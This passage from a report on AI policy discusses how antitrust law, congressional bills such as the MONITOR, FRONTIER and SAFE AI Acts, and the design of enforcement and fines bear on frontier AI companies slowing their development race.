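American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that even the risk of an investigation may deter companies from useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests.

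Antitrust law leaves companies some room to agree to slow down. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that joint research ventures and work on common standards can be judged under a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. He would treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

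Antitrust law mainly obstructs private agreements between companies to slow down, which is why Amodei says the second step of his plan needs government support. It doesn't stop one company from slowing down alone or Congress from slowing all of them.

Congress had passed no such law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as a full-speed takeoff lasts in Gan's scenario.

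The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence, according to Reason (November 2026). Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

### What a common rule would need

Any one company has some freedom to slow down. Anthropic could delay a model for months and stay solvent, and no law requires any company to train the next one. But a company that slows by more than its lead will probably lose its place, and Gan's figures suggest that its rivals would slow only a little in response. The companies are still trapped as a group, because no company can end the race by leaving it.

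A rule that ended the race would have to cover models that companies use internally. Recursive self-improvement happens before a model goes on sale, so a regulator who could only block releases would act too late. The rule would also need inspectors who could report a violation within weeks, and several measures of progress, since a company can get around any single one.

Fines would have to be enormous to deter cheating. In Gan's scenario, arriving a month earlier raises a company's expected value by about 2.5% by improving its chance at the prize. The Associated Press reported that the stock market valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, and 2.5% of that is about $44 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. The power to shut down a training run would probably deter cheating better than any fine a legislature is likely to pass.

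An American rule might work on its own for a while. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months. A rule strict enough to gain the time he wants could therefore use up the whole American lead, unless export controls lengthened that lead or China agreed to slow down.
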